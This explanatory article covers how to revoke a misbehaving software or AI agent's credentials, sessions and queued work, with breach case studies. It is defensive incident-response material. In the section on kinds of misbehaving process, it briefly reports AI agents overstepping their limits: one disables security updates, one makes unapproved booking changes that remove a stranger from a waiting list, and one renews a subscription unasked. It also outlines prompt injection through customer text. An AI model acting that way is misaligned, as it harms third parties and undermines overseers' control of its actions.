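# Revoking access from a misbehaving software agent embedded in live operations

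## What has to be removed when an automated process is cut off?

Revoking access from a software agent means taking away its ability to act inside an organisation's systems, usually because it has begun to do harm. This is part of incident response, the area of computer security and operations that deals with failures and break-ins as they happen. An agent that has run for months is harder to remove than one installed yesterday, because it holds keys to several systems, has started jobs that will continue without it, and does work that staff and other programs no longer do themselves.

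An agent is software that carries out tasks through tools and accounts with little step-by-step direction. When a language model chooses the steps, it is an AI agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly describes systems that make decisions and act towards complex goals with limited human supervision. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber agencies from other countries, adds that some of these systems can create sub-agents, each of which takes on part of the task. An organisation may therefore have more agents running than its staff started.

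### Accounts, keys and tokens

South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that an agent is another client program to the systems it contacts. Those systems therefore apply their usual two access checks to it. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether the requester may do what it asks. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a key, password, token or certificate.

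Programs often have their own accounts, called service accounts. Traditionally, the program using such an account did the same few things every day, so an administrator could say fairly exactly what the account was for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) contrasts this with an AI agent, which turns a goal into requests, picks its tools while running and hands parts of the job to others. The account's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide for a responder trying to find out which systems the agent has used.

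The simplest credential for a program is an API key, a fixed string of characters that the program sends with each request to a service's interface. Anyone with a copy can use it, and Surapani and colleagues note that the service cannot tell the intended agent from an impostor.

In OAuth, a widely used standard for authorisation, a user or administrator approves a program's access once, and that approval, called a grant, remains in force. Under the grant, a server issues access tokens, which are credentials that the program presents with each request and that usually last minutes or hours. Cancelling a single token leaves the grant in place, so the program can still get a new one. Cancelling the grant may leave the last token working until it expires. A session is a period in which a service treats a client as logged in and doesn't ask it to prove its identity again.

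### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an AI agent that reads complaints, checks the orders and refunds customers. The agent has worked without much trouble since the spring, but one afternoon it starts refunding orders that do not qualify.

The agent and three other services at the shop (invoicing, fraud checks and the monthly accounts) use the same API key for the payment provider. A grant gives the agent access to the customer database through 60-minute tokens. It has also opened a 12-hour session with the shop's cloud storage provider. Forty refunds it has approved are in a queue, and a separate payment program pays them from there with its own credential. A nightly job retries refunds that failed during the day. Two sub-agents are also running, one examining photographs of damaged goods and the other writing to customers.

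An engineer ends the agent's program. Everything else on the list is still there.

| What remains | Why ending the program leaves it in place | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| API key shared with three other services | The payment provider accepts the key from any program that sends it | A new key for the other three services, and an end to the old one |
| Grant for the customer database | The approval is on file at the server that issues tokens | Revoking the grant and any 60-minute access token still valid |
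| 12-hour cloud session | The session runs by the clock at the cloud company | Ending the session there |
| 40 queued refunds | A different program pays them | Holding the queue and checking each refund |
| Nightly job | A scheduler starts it, whether or not the agent is running | Disabling the schedule entry |
| Two sub-agents | Each is a program of its own, with access that the agent passed on | Stopping each one and revoking what it holds |

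### The four things to deal with

A responder has to deal with the running program, its authority, anything it has left behind or started, and others' reliance on it. Dealing with one of these is little evidence that the rest have been dealt with.

Ending the running program stops it from choosing new actions. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what this and other signs commonly taken as proof of a shutdown actually establish. The end of a process shows only that one observed process has ended, and authority may already have passed into remote tasks, credentials or queues.

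OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations. Ending a task might not invalidate a token that another service already holds, and revoking a credential does not halt work that is under way. In the refund agent's case, the grant can still yield access tokens after the agent's program has stopped. Even after the grant and the key are both removed, the 40 refunds still go out, because the program that pays them never used the agent's credentials.

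The hardest things to list are those the agent has already set in motion. Zhu and Wang use "carrier" for any object that can preserve or exercise authority after the program that created it has gone. Their examples include child processes, sessions, timers, queue records, scheduled entries, reservations and records of things to retry. In one case they describe, an agent places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it and sees the local process end. The cancellation, revocation and exit are all real, but the queue accepted the message before any of them happened, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

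For this reason they allow three verdicts on a shutdown: the old authority can have no further effect within the systems under examination, it demonstrably still can, or the evidence is inconclusive. They count a timeout as inconclusive, never as success. They also prove that if an outside service offers no way to inspect or block pending work, no evidence from elsewhere can reliably show whether the shutdown is finished. The proof concerns an idealised model, but the point carries over easily to practice. A responder who cannot see into a supplier's queue should record its state as unknown.

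Reliance is a different obstacle, because it makes the removal itself harmful. Cancelling the refund agent's API key without warning also cuts off invoicing, fraud checks and the monthly accounts from the payment provider. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing agents by contract, takes up the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that ending an AI agent may be costly or impractical where much depends on it. It proposes narrowing the agent's scope in such cases instead of ending it outright, under remedies and notice periods the parties have agreed beforehand. The refund agent, for example, could keep reading complaints while a person makes the payments.

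Sharing also makes it harder to decide how much to remove. *VERA* (2026), a proposal by Liu, Yu and Jiang for withdrawing authority that one agent has passed to another, identifies two opposite errors. Cutting off everything downstream of the withdrawn authority also cuts off shared agents that have a valid permission from somewhere else, while stopping at the boundary of one organisation misses agents that the authority reached in another. If the shop's returns desk also used the photograph-reading sub-agent under its own permission, the right step would be to remove only the authority that the sub-agent received from the refund agent. Few responders will have good enough records to do this quickly.

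### Pausing, revoking, rotating, evicting, decommissioning

People often use "shut it off" to mean several actions with different results. Pausing suspends the program but keeps its identity, permissions and unfinished work, so that someone can resume it. Revocation invalidates a credential or grant before it expires. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one and invalidates the old one. The shared API key needs rotation because the three other services need a working key and the refund agent must not receive it.

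Containment limits what the process can do during the investigation. Setting the refund agent's payment limit to zero, for example, would contain it without destroying evidence. Eviction goes further by removing every usable credential and every foothold, meaning anything left behind that gives access, such as an added account or an altered configuration. Decommissioning permanently retires the agent, along with its identity, permissions, schedules and stored data.

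The difference between revoking and decommissioning an agent matters after the emergency has passed. South warns that an agent identity that has only been revoked may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, and calls this a dormant but persistent threat. South recommends deleting the identity centrally and sending the deletion to every connected system. The SCIM standard, which Booth and colleagues list as a candidate for managing agents, is designed to create, update and revoke identities across systems.

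Surapani and colleagues worry instead that people will confuse revocation with deletion and lose the audit records, so they propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired). An organisation can address both concerns by removing every permission and trust relationship while keeping the record of who the agent was and what it did. Deleting the refund agent's account on the first afternoon could make it much harder to work out which refunds were wrong.

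*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes software that would manage agents much as an operating system manages programs. When terminating an agent, the software would cancel outstanding tool requests, revoke tokens, close sessions and write a final audit record. These steps cover much of the refund agent's inventory, but the design does not mention the nightly job or the other services that use the key.

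### Three kinds of misbehaving process

The same burst of wrong refunds could have three quite different causes, and the cause decides which part of the removal matters most.

Faulty automation does the wrong thing because of an error in its code, configuration or data. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which a small coordination flaw makes a group of agents repeatedly replan and hand tasks to one another until they strain the system's resources. No attacker is involved, and there is no particular reason to think anyone has copied the credentials. The responder's urgent jobs are to halt the program and intercept the work already in the queue. Once engineers have corrected the error, the process can usually return under the same identity.

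When an intruder has taken over a legitimate integration, stopping the agent may not shut the intruder out, because a copied key works just as well from another machine. The directorate's guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose outputs other agents have come to trust. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection. The responder has to replace every credential the agent could read, not only those that show signs of misuse, and look for other ways the intruder could get back in. The organisation may well want to restore the integration afterwards with new credentials.

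The remaining kind is an AI agent that pursues its assigned task by unacceptable means. The directorate's guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. A real case followed within months. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo this. The harm was small, but it affected a stranger and happened in a system that the assistant's user did not control.

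OpenAI explains why conventional software seldom fails like this. If an invoice program encounters an expiring subscription, it stops because renewal is outside its rules. An employee would recognise renewal as a new commitment and ask first. An AI agent may infer that renewing would help it process the invoices and attempt the payment, and both the supplier and the amount may be within its limits.

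The responder may find no stolen key and no line of code to correct. A search for forbidden actions can also come back empty, because every action may have passed its permission check. The review has to cover everything the agent could reach, including other people's systems, where the organisation cannot undo changes by itself. Restarting the agent with the same instructions and permissions leaves the cause in place. A clean test run does not prove much either because, according to the directorate's guidance, an agent can act differently on prompts that appear identical.

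Some incidents fall between the last two kinds. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a customer complaint, and the agent carries them out. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation, because the agent acts on untrusted text with the authority of the person it works for. The outsider never holds a credential, so rotating the API key doesn't stop the attack if the agent gets the new key and keeps reading the same complaints.

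## How does revoking a credential work, and how long does it take?

Each time the refund agent reads a customer record, it sends the database an access token that the authorisation server, or issuer, gave it under the grant. The database checks the token before it returns anything. An administrator revokes access at the issuer, but the agent does its damage at the database, so the speed of a revocation depends on how the change reaches the database.

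### From the grant to the request

Along with the first access token under a grant, the issuer often gives the program a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to get new access tokens. When the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets another access token without new approval. Agents depend on this more than most programs because, as South notes, a long task can outlast the first access token. A program with a service account may instead present its own password or key whenever it needs a token, and that credential then serves the same purpose as the refresh token.

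How the database checks a token depends on the token's design. A self-contained token carries its permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The database verifies the signature, checks the expiry time and answers the request without contacting the issuer. This is quick and works even when the issuer is offline, but the database can't tell a cancelled token from a valid one. A reference token is a string that points to a record at the issuer. The database has to look up that record, so a cancellation takes effect at the next look-up.

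### Why cancelling one token can leave the grant intact

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard method for cancelling OAuth tokens, in which a program sends a token it no longer needs to an address at the issuer. Every issuer that follows the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens. The standard only recommends the same for access tokens, because an issuer has no direct way to recall a self-contained one.

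Cancelling one token may also cancel others, depending on which token the request names and on the issuer's policy. An issuer that cancels a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens issued under the same grant, if it is able to cancel access tokens. If the request names an access token, the issuer may cancel the refresh token too. A responder who finds the refund agent's current access token in a log and cancels nothing else may delay the agent only until it fetches a new one.

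A success reply from the issuer does not prove that the intended token has been cancelled. The issuer returns the same code for a token it has just cancelled and for one it does not recognise, on the reasoning that an unrecognised token is useless anyway. If a responder pastes in the wrong string, the issuer still reports success and the real token keeps working. Lodderstedt and colleagues also allow for a delay during which only some of the issuer's servers have registered the cancellation.

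Only the program that received a token can cancel it this way, which suited the method's original purpose of cleaning up after a user logs out or uninstalls an application. An incident responder normally has to use the issuer's administration console instead, and what a "revoke" button does there varies by product.

### Querying the issuer

A second standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), lets the checker ask the issuer whether a token is still active. The checker sends the token, and the issuer answers yes or no, with optional details such as the token's permissions and expiry time. A "no" comes without a reason, so a responder cannot tell from the reply alone whether the token expired or someone revoked it.

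The query also works for self-contained tokens, so a token's format doesn't determine how long it will keep working after revocation. A responder has to find out how each receiving system handles it.

Querying the issuer for every request is slow and adds to its load, so the standard allows the checker to store an answer and reuse it for a while. Richer points out that a revoked token can still work during that time. The checker must not reuse an answer after the token expires, and highly sensitive systems can turn off storage and accept the extra traffic.

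### Calculating the residual access time

The residual access time is the time between the order to revoke and the last moment at which the old authority still works. Let *L* be the token's remaining lifetime when the issuer cancels it, *p* the propagation delay (the time the cancellation takes to reach every server that answers queries), and *c* the longest time for which the checker reuses a stored answer. If the checker relies on the signature alone, the residual access time *R* is simply

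*R* = *L*

If the checker queries the issuer, the token stops working when it expires or when the last outdated answer runs out, whichever comes first, so in the worst case

*R* = min(*L*, *p* + *c*)

An agent usually has several credentials, and it keeps some access until the last of them fails. For the whole set,

*R*(set) = max(*R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₙ)

Suppose the shop revokes the refund agent's access at 14:00 and the change reaches all of the issuer's servers at once. The agent obtained its current database token at 13:50 and opened its cloud session at 09:00.

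| Credential | What the receiving system does | Works until | Residual access time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute database token | Checks the signature only | 14:50 | 50 minutes |
| The same token | Queries the issuer and reuses answers for five minutes | 14:05 | 5 minutes |
| 12-hour cloud session | Accepts it until it expires, unless someone ends sessions separately | 21:00 | 7 hours |
| Shared API key | Accepts it until someone invalidates it | No expiry | As long as rotation takes |

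The agent's credentials together have a residual access time of at least seven hours if nobody ends the cloud session. This rises to 20 hours if staff need until 10:00 the next morning to give the other three services a new API key. Cutting the database token's lifetime from 60 minutes to five would not change either figure, so the responder is better off focusing on whichever credential lasts longest.

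The formulas count from when the issuer records the cancellation, which is usually later than the order to revoke access. A delay between the two can extend the agent's access by more than the delay itself. If the order comes at 14:00 but nobody cancels the grant until 14:55, the agent will have renewed its token at 14:50. With local checking, the new token works until 15:50.

### Delays in the providers' own documentation

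On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, an administrator can leave a temporary credential in place and remove everything it permits. The credential still proves which session is making a request, but AWS checks the session's permissions each time. AWS's documentation seems to contradict itself about whether temporary credentials can be revoked, though the difference is mostly one of wording. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that they remain valid until they expire and cannot be revoked, while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how to revoke them.

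This matters because the credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, depending on their type and settings. A program often works through a role, which is a set of permissions it takes on for a limited session. AWS sets these sessions to one hour by default and lets customers extend them to 12 hours, the length of the refund agent's session.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a separate function that administrators use to end sessions early. It adds a rule to the role that denies every action to sessions that began before a cut-off time. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds into the future to catch sessions opened while the rule is still taking effect. The rule doesn't affect sessions that begin later, so the responder must also remove the agent's permission to open new ones. This kind of rule also doesn't affect requests signed with a long-term key. Everyone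 else using the role loses access too, and may lose unsaved work. AWS offers narrower rules that deny a single named session, which would suit a shop whose refund agent shares a role with other programs.

Removing a permission from the role may not be enough. A storage folder, for example, can have its own list of who may use it, and a session on that list keeps its access unless a rule explicitly denies it.

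None of these changes takes effect instantly. AWS warns that new rules may take a few minutes to work. According to its *Troubleshoot IAM*, this is because the company has to copy each change between servers and regions, and some servers keep using stored copies until those expire. AWS advises customers to verify that a change has spread before their operations depend on it. If the shop's provider works the same way, ending the refund agent's session at 14:00 cuts off its access a few minutes later instead of at 21:00.

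Google's cloud has similar delays, depending on how an administrator removes access. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes effect in about two minutes, while a change to group membership takes several minutes and potentially hours. Adding an account to a group generally takes effect faster than removing one. If an agent got its access through a group, removing it from that group will therefore probably take longer to work than changing the access policy.

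Okta, which sells identity management software, has documented a "kill switch" for AI agents that was a manual procedure as of June 2026. An administrator disables the agent's record, then its linked application, then the associated authorisation server. After that, the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them as well. Access tokens from one of Okta's standard servers have a fixed lifetime of 60 minutes, so an agent could keep its access for most of an hour after the third step. Disabling the authorisation server also cuts off any other programs that get their tokens from it.

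The product did not trigger the switch automatically in response to policy violations or odd behaviour. Okta recommended that customers who need a quick response set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps. It planned automatic triggers but had not released any. The residual access time of an agent managed this way therefore includes the time a person takes to see the alert and complete the three steps.

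### Notifying the checkers

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, gives most access tokens a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft says the variation keeps programs from all renewing at once. It also reports that it tried shorter lifetimes, but they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It turned instead to having the issuer notify the services that accept its tokens when something important happens to an account.

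The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, has written common rules for such notices. Its Shared Signals Framework sets out how one system sends security events to another, either by pushing them or by letting the receiver collect them. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines session events, such as a session being revoked. A companion standard, RISC, covers changes to an account's security. The OpenID Foundation (2025) presented the three as the first global standards for sharing security events in real time.

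All three have been final since the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* recorded their approval on 2 September 2025. The following month, several companies tested their products against the final versions of the first two, according to the foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). An additional profile, meant to make CAEP products work together, went out for review in July 2026, but in September the working group decided to revise it and restart the reviews, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

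In Microsoft's version, called continuous access evaluation, Entra sends an event when an administrator disables or deletes a user's account, changes its password or revokes all its refresh tokens, among other triggers. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but allows for up to 15 minutes. The tradeoff is that tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours.

Suppose an agent works under an employee's account and received one of these long-lived tokens at 13:50. If an administrator revokes the account's refresh tokens at 14:00, access ends by 14:15 if the event arrives. Otherwise, the token works until 17:50 the next day. Removing the account from a group is not on Microsoft's list of events, and the company warns that changes to group membership can take up to a day to take effect. In urgent cases, it recommends revoking the user's sessions.

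Microsoft's claim that the longer lifetime has no effect on security holds only where the receiving service gets the events and acts on them. For *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), the security company ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and other resources, and found support for continuous access evaluation in only 33 of them, about 4.5%. The services that manage Azure's cloud resources, its storage and its stored keys showed no sign of support. Only seven of the 33 had tokens with the extended lifetime, however, so the 28-hour exposure is less common than Microsoft's general description suggests.

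ERNW also timed revocations at four of the main services. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected the old token after 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes, even when an administrator had explicitly revoked the account's tokens. Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft's services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Each figure comes from three measurements, with a test request sent every ten seconds. That gives a fair idea of the normal delay but can't establish the longest, so Microsoft's figure of 15 minutes is safer for planning.

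Service accounts get less protection than people do. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a feature that covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft looks after. The program's developer also has to opt in. The sign-in logs show whether a program received a token that supports the feature, which is worth checking before an incident. If it did, disabling or deleting the account triggers the revocation.

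*Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) explains a further step that Microsoft publicised in August 2026. An administrator can mark a program's account as compromised, which ends its current access. A separate access policy can then block accounts with that mark from signing in again. The shop could use this for an agent that works through Microsoft Graph, but it wouldn't help with the payment provider or the customer database.

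### Revoking everything at once

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a responder to cancel every token an account has at a given issuer with one request. Under the draft, an outside party such as a security monitoring tool names a user, and the issuer must revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login before it issues any more. Cancelling access tokens is optional, because Parecki accepts that an issuer may have no practical way to recall self-contained ones.

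The draft is organised around users, which suits some agents poorly. If an agent works under an employee's account, the request also logs the employee out everywhere. The issuer's success reply means only that revocation has begun. Parecki adds an optional second message to tell responders when it has finished, sent through Shared Signals once all the tokens are gone and the login requirement is in force.

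The proposal has no official status. Parecki submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the OAuth standards, and the draft expired at the end of August 2026 without the organisation's endorsement.

Even if the issuer confirms that it has finished, later stages of the revocation remain unchecked. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, a sender queues the event, a receiver acknowledges it and then stores it, every gateway enforces it, and finally no forbidden action takes effect. A gateway here is a checkpoint that admits or refuses an agent's requests to its tools.

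One experiment tested whether the early stages of a revocation are good evidence of the later ones. It used 16 cloud machines, with an identity server sending revocations to two receivers and each receiver passing them on to four gateways. The experiment then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else running. The receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation as usual, but its four gateways still admitted all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. Every admitted call changed a file or a database. This happened in all 30 rounds and again on a second set of machines. With the connection open, the gateways refused every call.

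In a smaller test, an AI agent chose its own calls. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault in place, it made 344, all of which got through, and the runs produced 145 changes to files or databases.

Liu and colleagues caused the fault themselves, and the 112 calls are the share they had assigned to the blocked side, so the experiment doesn't show how often such faults occur. It does show that the usual confirmation looks the same whether or not the gateways have acted. In a review of eight fault scenarios, treating a revocation as finished once the receiver had stored it was wrong in seven. Waiting for every gateway to confirm was still wrong in five, because it left out what the agent's calls had done.

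For a responder, this means getting confirmation from the systems that refuse requests, then checking the files, payments or records the agent could have changed. It also limits the formula, because when a notice is lost, the propagation delay *p* has no upper bound and access ends only when the token expires. Long-lived tokens backed by notices are therefore faster to revoke when the notice arrives, but slower when it is lost.

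### What happened with web certificates

The web has dealt with the same problem for about three decades. A website's certificate links its address to a cryptographic key, and an organisation called a certificate authority signs it. The browser checks the signature locally, much as the refund agent's database checks a self-contained token. If someone steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but the signature will still pass that check, so the browser needs separate notice of the revocation.

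At first, authorities published lists of revoked certificates for browsers to download. The lists grew long, and a downloaded copy soon went out of date. A protocol called OCSP, standardised in 1999, let the browser ask the authority about a single certificate instead. This slowed page loading and showed the authority which sites people visited. When no answer came, browsers generally loaded the page anyway, because refusing would have made every website depend on the authority's servers. Someone interfering with the connection could therefore defeat the check by blocking the reply.

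A later refinement let websites fetch a recent signed answer and send it with their certificates, but many sites never set this up. Chrome stopped making routine OCSP queries in 2012 and began distributing a short list of important revocations with its updates. Firefox later adopted a compressed format that covers far more certificates. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that serves a large part of the web, closed its OCSP service in August 2025.

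The industry also responded by making certificates expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, allowed lifetimes of up to five years in 2012. By 2020 the maximum was 398 days. In April 2025 the forum voted to shorten it further in scheduled stages.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
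| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The forum's rules also don't require issuers to publish revocation information for certificates that last seven days or less, since these will soon expire anyway. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last about six days.

If a browser goes ahead without an answer to its revocation check, the formula gives a residual access time equal to the certificate's remaining lifetime. The current limit on certificate lifetimes cuts the worst case from over a year to about six and a half months. That is a large improvement for the web, but six and a half months is far too long when an agent is sending out wrong refunds. The timetable applies only to publicly trusted website certificates. Many companies run a private certificate authority for their internal programs and can choose lifetimes of hours.

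Short-lived certificates need automatic renewal. Automation also helps when certificates must be replaced quickly, as DigiCert's customers found in 2024 when the certificate authority revoked tens of thousands at short notice. But it can hinder a responder, because a renewal service will keep issuing certificates to the refund agent, however short-lived each one is, until someone removes the agent's permission to get them.

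## Why does access come back after it has been revoked?

Unwanted access sometimes returns a day or several months after responders revoke all the access they know about. One cause is a missed credential, which stayed valid because nobody had listed it or someone thought it didn't matter. A complete inventory prevents this. The other cause is persistence, which is any method that unwanted software or an intruder uses to keep access through restarts, clean-ups and password changes. Removing it usually requires rebuilding the affected systems from a trusted source and replacing any key that can issue new credentials.

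Almost all the public evidence comes from break-ins by people, and most of it from removals that went wrong at some point, because organisations rarely publish accounts of removals that worked the first time. Published cases can therefore explain how access comes back, but not how often it does, or whether a method that failed at one company usually works elsewhere. The intruders in these cases also wanted to return, so if the refund agent merely had a bug, the shop's engineers would have an easier job than most of these companies did.

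### Cloudflare's four missed credentials

In October 2023 an intruder broke into Okta and obtained credentials belonging to its customers, including Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries and protects website traffic. According to TechTarget, Cloudflare announced on 20 October that its responders had detected and contained the attack. Cloudflare meant to rotate all of the thousands of leaked credentials but missed four.

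Cloudflare left four credentials active because it mistakenly believed they were unused, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas. One was a token that gave a supplier's service remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, including its internal wiki and bug tracker. The other three were service accounts. One had administrator rights over the bug tracker, another could reach the company's source code, and the last gave access to a separate cloud environment with no customer data.

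Lack of use is a poor reason to keep a credential. Revoking it does no harm if nothing depends on it, and anything that breaks reveals a mistake in the inventory.

The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, nearly four weeks after the theft from Okta. On 16 November they used the administrator account to create a second account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare removed the first. On 22 November they installed remote-control software on the Atlassian server. The next afternoon they added the stolen service account to a group of administrators, which set off an automatic alert.

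| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 16:00 | The alert reaches the security team |
| 16:35 | Staff disable the stolen service account |
| 17:23 | Staff find and disable the account that the intruder created |
| 21:31 | Staff block the intruder's known network addresses |
| 24 November, 10:44 | The intruder's last known activity |
| 11:59 | Staff remove the remote-control software |

Staff disabled the stolen account 35 minutes after the alert, but the intruder was active for another 18 hours. The intruder had got in with a missed credential and, by the time anyone noticed, had two footholds that didn't need it.

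Cloudflare's clean-up took over a month and was the company's highest priority. It rotated more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder, and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It also searched for forgotten accounts and for secrets that staff had left in bug reports or source code. The intruder had tried and failed to enter an unfinished data centre in São Paulo. Cloudflare sent equipment from that site back to the manufacturers and replaced it, even though they found nothing.

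Much of this work was a precaution. Cloudflare's logs showed no successful access beyond the Atlassian systems and the isolated cloud environment, and CrowdStrike, a security company it hired, found nothing that Cloudflare's staff had missed. But the intruder had read internal pages about remote access, secret rotation and the response to the Okta breach, and Cloudflare did not want to rely on its logs being complete. A smaller clean-up might have worked just as well, but the outcome can't show whether it would have, because the result would look the same whether the clean-up was excessive or just sufficient.

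### A repeat break-in at the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive, a large digital library, had a similar experience in October 2024, after attackers stole its data and flooded its site with traffic until it went offline. On 20 October, a few days after the archive said publicly that it was recovering, people who had once written to it received an email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Stolen Access Tokens Lead to New Internet Archive Breach*, the sender accused the archive of failing to rotate many of the API keys exposed in its GitLab code storage system. The sender said that one of them was a token for Zendesk, the archive's customer service platform, with access to more than 800,000 support tickets.

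Dark Reading's *Internet Archive Gets Pummeled in Round 2 Breach* (2024) attributes the claim that a token was stolen to the intruders. Some evidence supports it. Paganini (2024), in *Internet Archive was breached twice in a month*, notes that the messages arrived as replies to people's old removal requests, which would be hard to arrange without access to the ticket system. He also reports that the archive had received repeated alerts about the exposed tokens. If so, it knew about the leak and still hadn't rotated everything the leak exposed.

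### How the list grew after the Salesloft Drift thefts

Cloudflare and the Internet Archive each knew about a theft but failed to revoke all the stolen credentials. In August 2025, hundreds of organisations had to work out what to revoke while their supplier was still discovering what had been stolen.

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to customers. Its owner, Salesloft, lets these companies connect it to other services, above all Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. Each connection relies on a credential, and Drift held large numbers of them. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into its account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took OAuth tokens, the credentials for the companies' connections.

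*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025), reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token belonging to Drift's Salesforce connection. Salesloft said customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

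On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues broadened that advice. They confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. They told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Anyone who had followed the original notice exactly would have left all their other connections in place for eight days.

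Companies also couldn't rely on being warned. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found that the email connection had exposed one of its mailboxes.

Who could revoke a credential depended on its type. Salesloft rotated the keys behind the OAuth connections it managed, which invalidated all the affected tokens at once. It couldn't do this for customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key, so they had to revoke the key at that service themselves. The refund agent's payment key would also have to be revoked at the payment service.

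Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, then restored its connections in stages. Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated, dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. That end date is 16 days after the mass revocation, although Salesloft had said in the meantime that it saw no sign of continuing malicious activity. Its summary doesn't describe what the intruder did in those 16 days, so the activity may have been serious or only failed attempts. The intruder had also added a guest user and set up automated workflows in the GitHub account, neither of which depends on a customer's token. Salesloft later stopped allowing access to GitHub through outside collaborators or personal access tokens.

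### Credentials inside the stolen data

Revoking the tokens ended the exports, but the intruder still had the data it had already copied. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder stole the records mainly to find more credentials. It searched them for cloud keys, passwords and database tokens, which customers often paste into support requests.

Cloudflare, again among the victims, found that the intruder had copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August (Cloudflare, 2025). Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned that it was affected on 23 August, by which time cutting off Drift was the smaller part of the work it had to do.

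Cloudflare's staff wrote tools to search the stolen text for possible secrets and found 104 working tokens for Cloudflare's own services. They rotated all of them, though they had seen no suspicious use of any. Cloudflare also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, not only Drift, and reconnected them one at a time with new credentials that it now replaces weekly. It replaced credentials for all its third-party internet services without waiting for evidence against any particular one, whereas two years earlier it had not replaced credentials it thought were idle.

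A break-in that November suggests what may happen when one of these secondary credentials survives. Gainsight, which sells customer relationship software, had confirmed it was a victim of the Drift thefts, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025). Intruders then used Gainsight's connections to reach other companies' Salesforce data. A Google researcher said more than 200 Salesforce systems were potentially affected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances* (2025).

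The criminal group ShinyHunters said it used secrets from the Drift thefts to enter Gainsight, then reached another 285 Salesforce systems, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach*. Both the number and the route are the group's own claims, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate. If the route is right, a credential exposed in August still worked in the autumn at a company that knew it had been a victim.

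If an intruder had controlled the refund agent, the shop would have to do as Cloudflare did and search the customer complaints for credentials.

### How long leaked keys keep working

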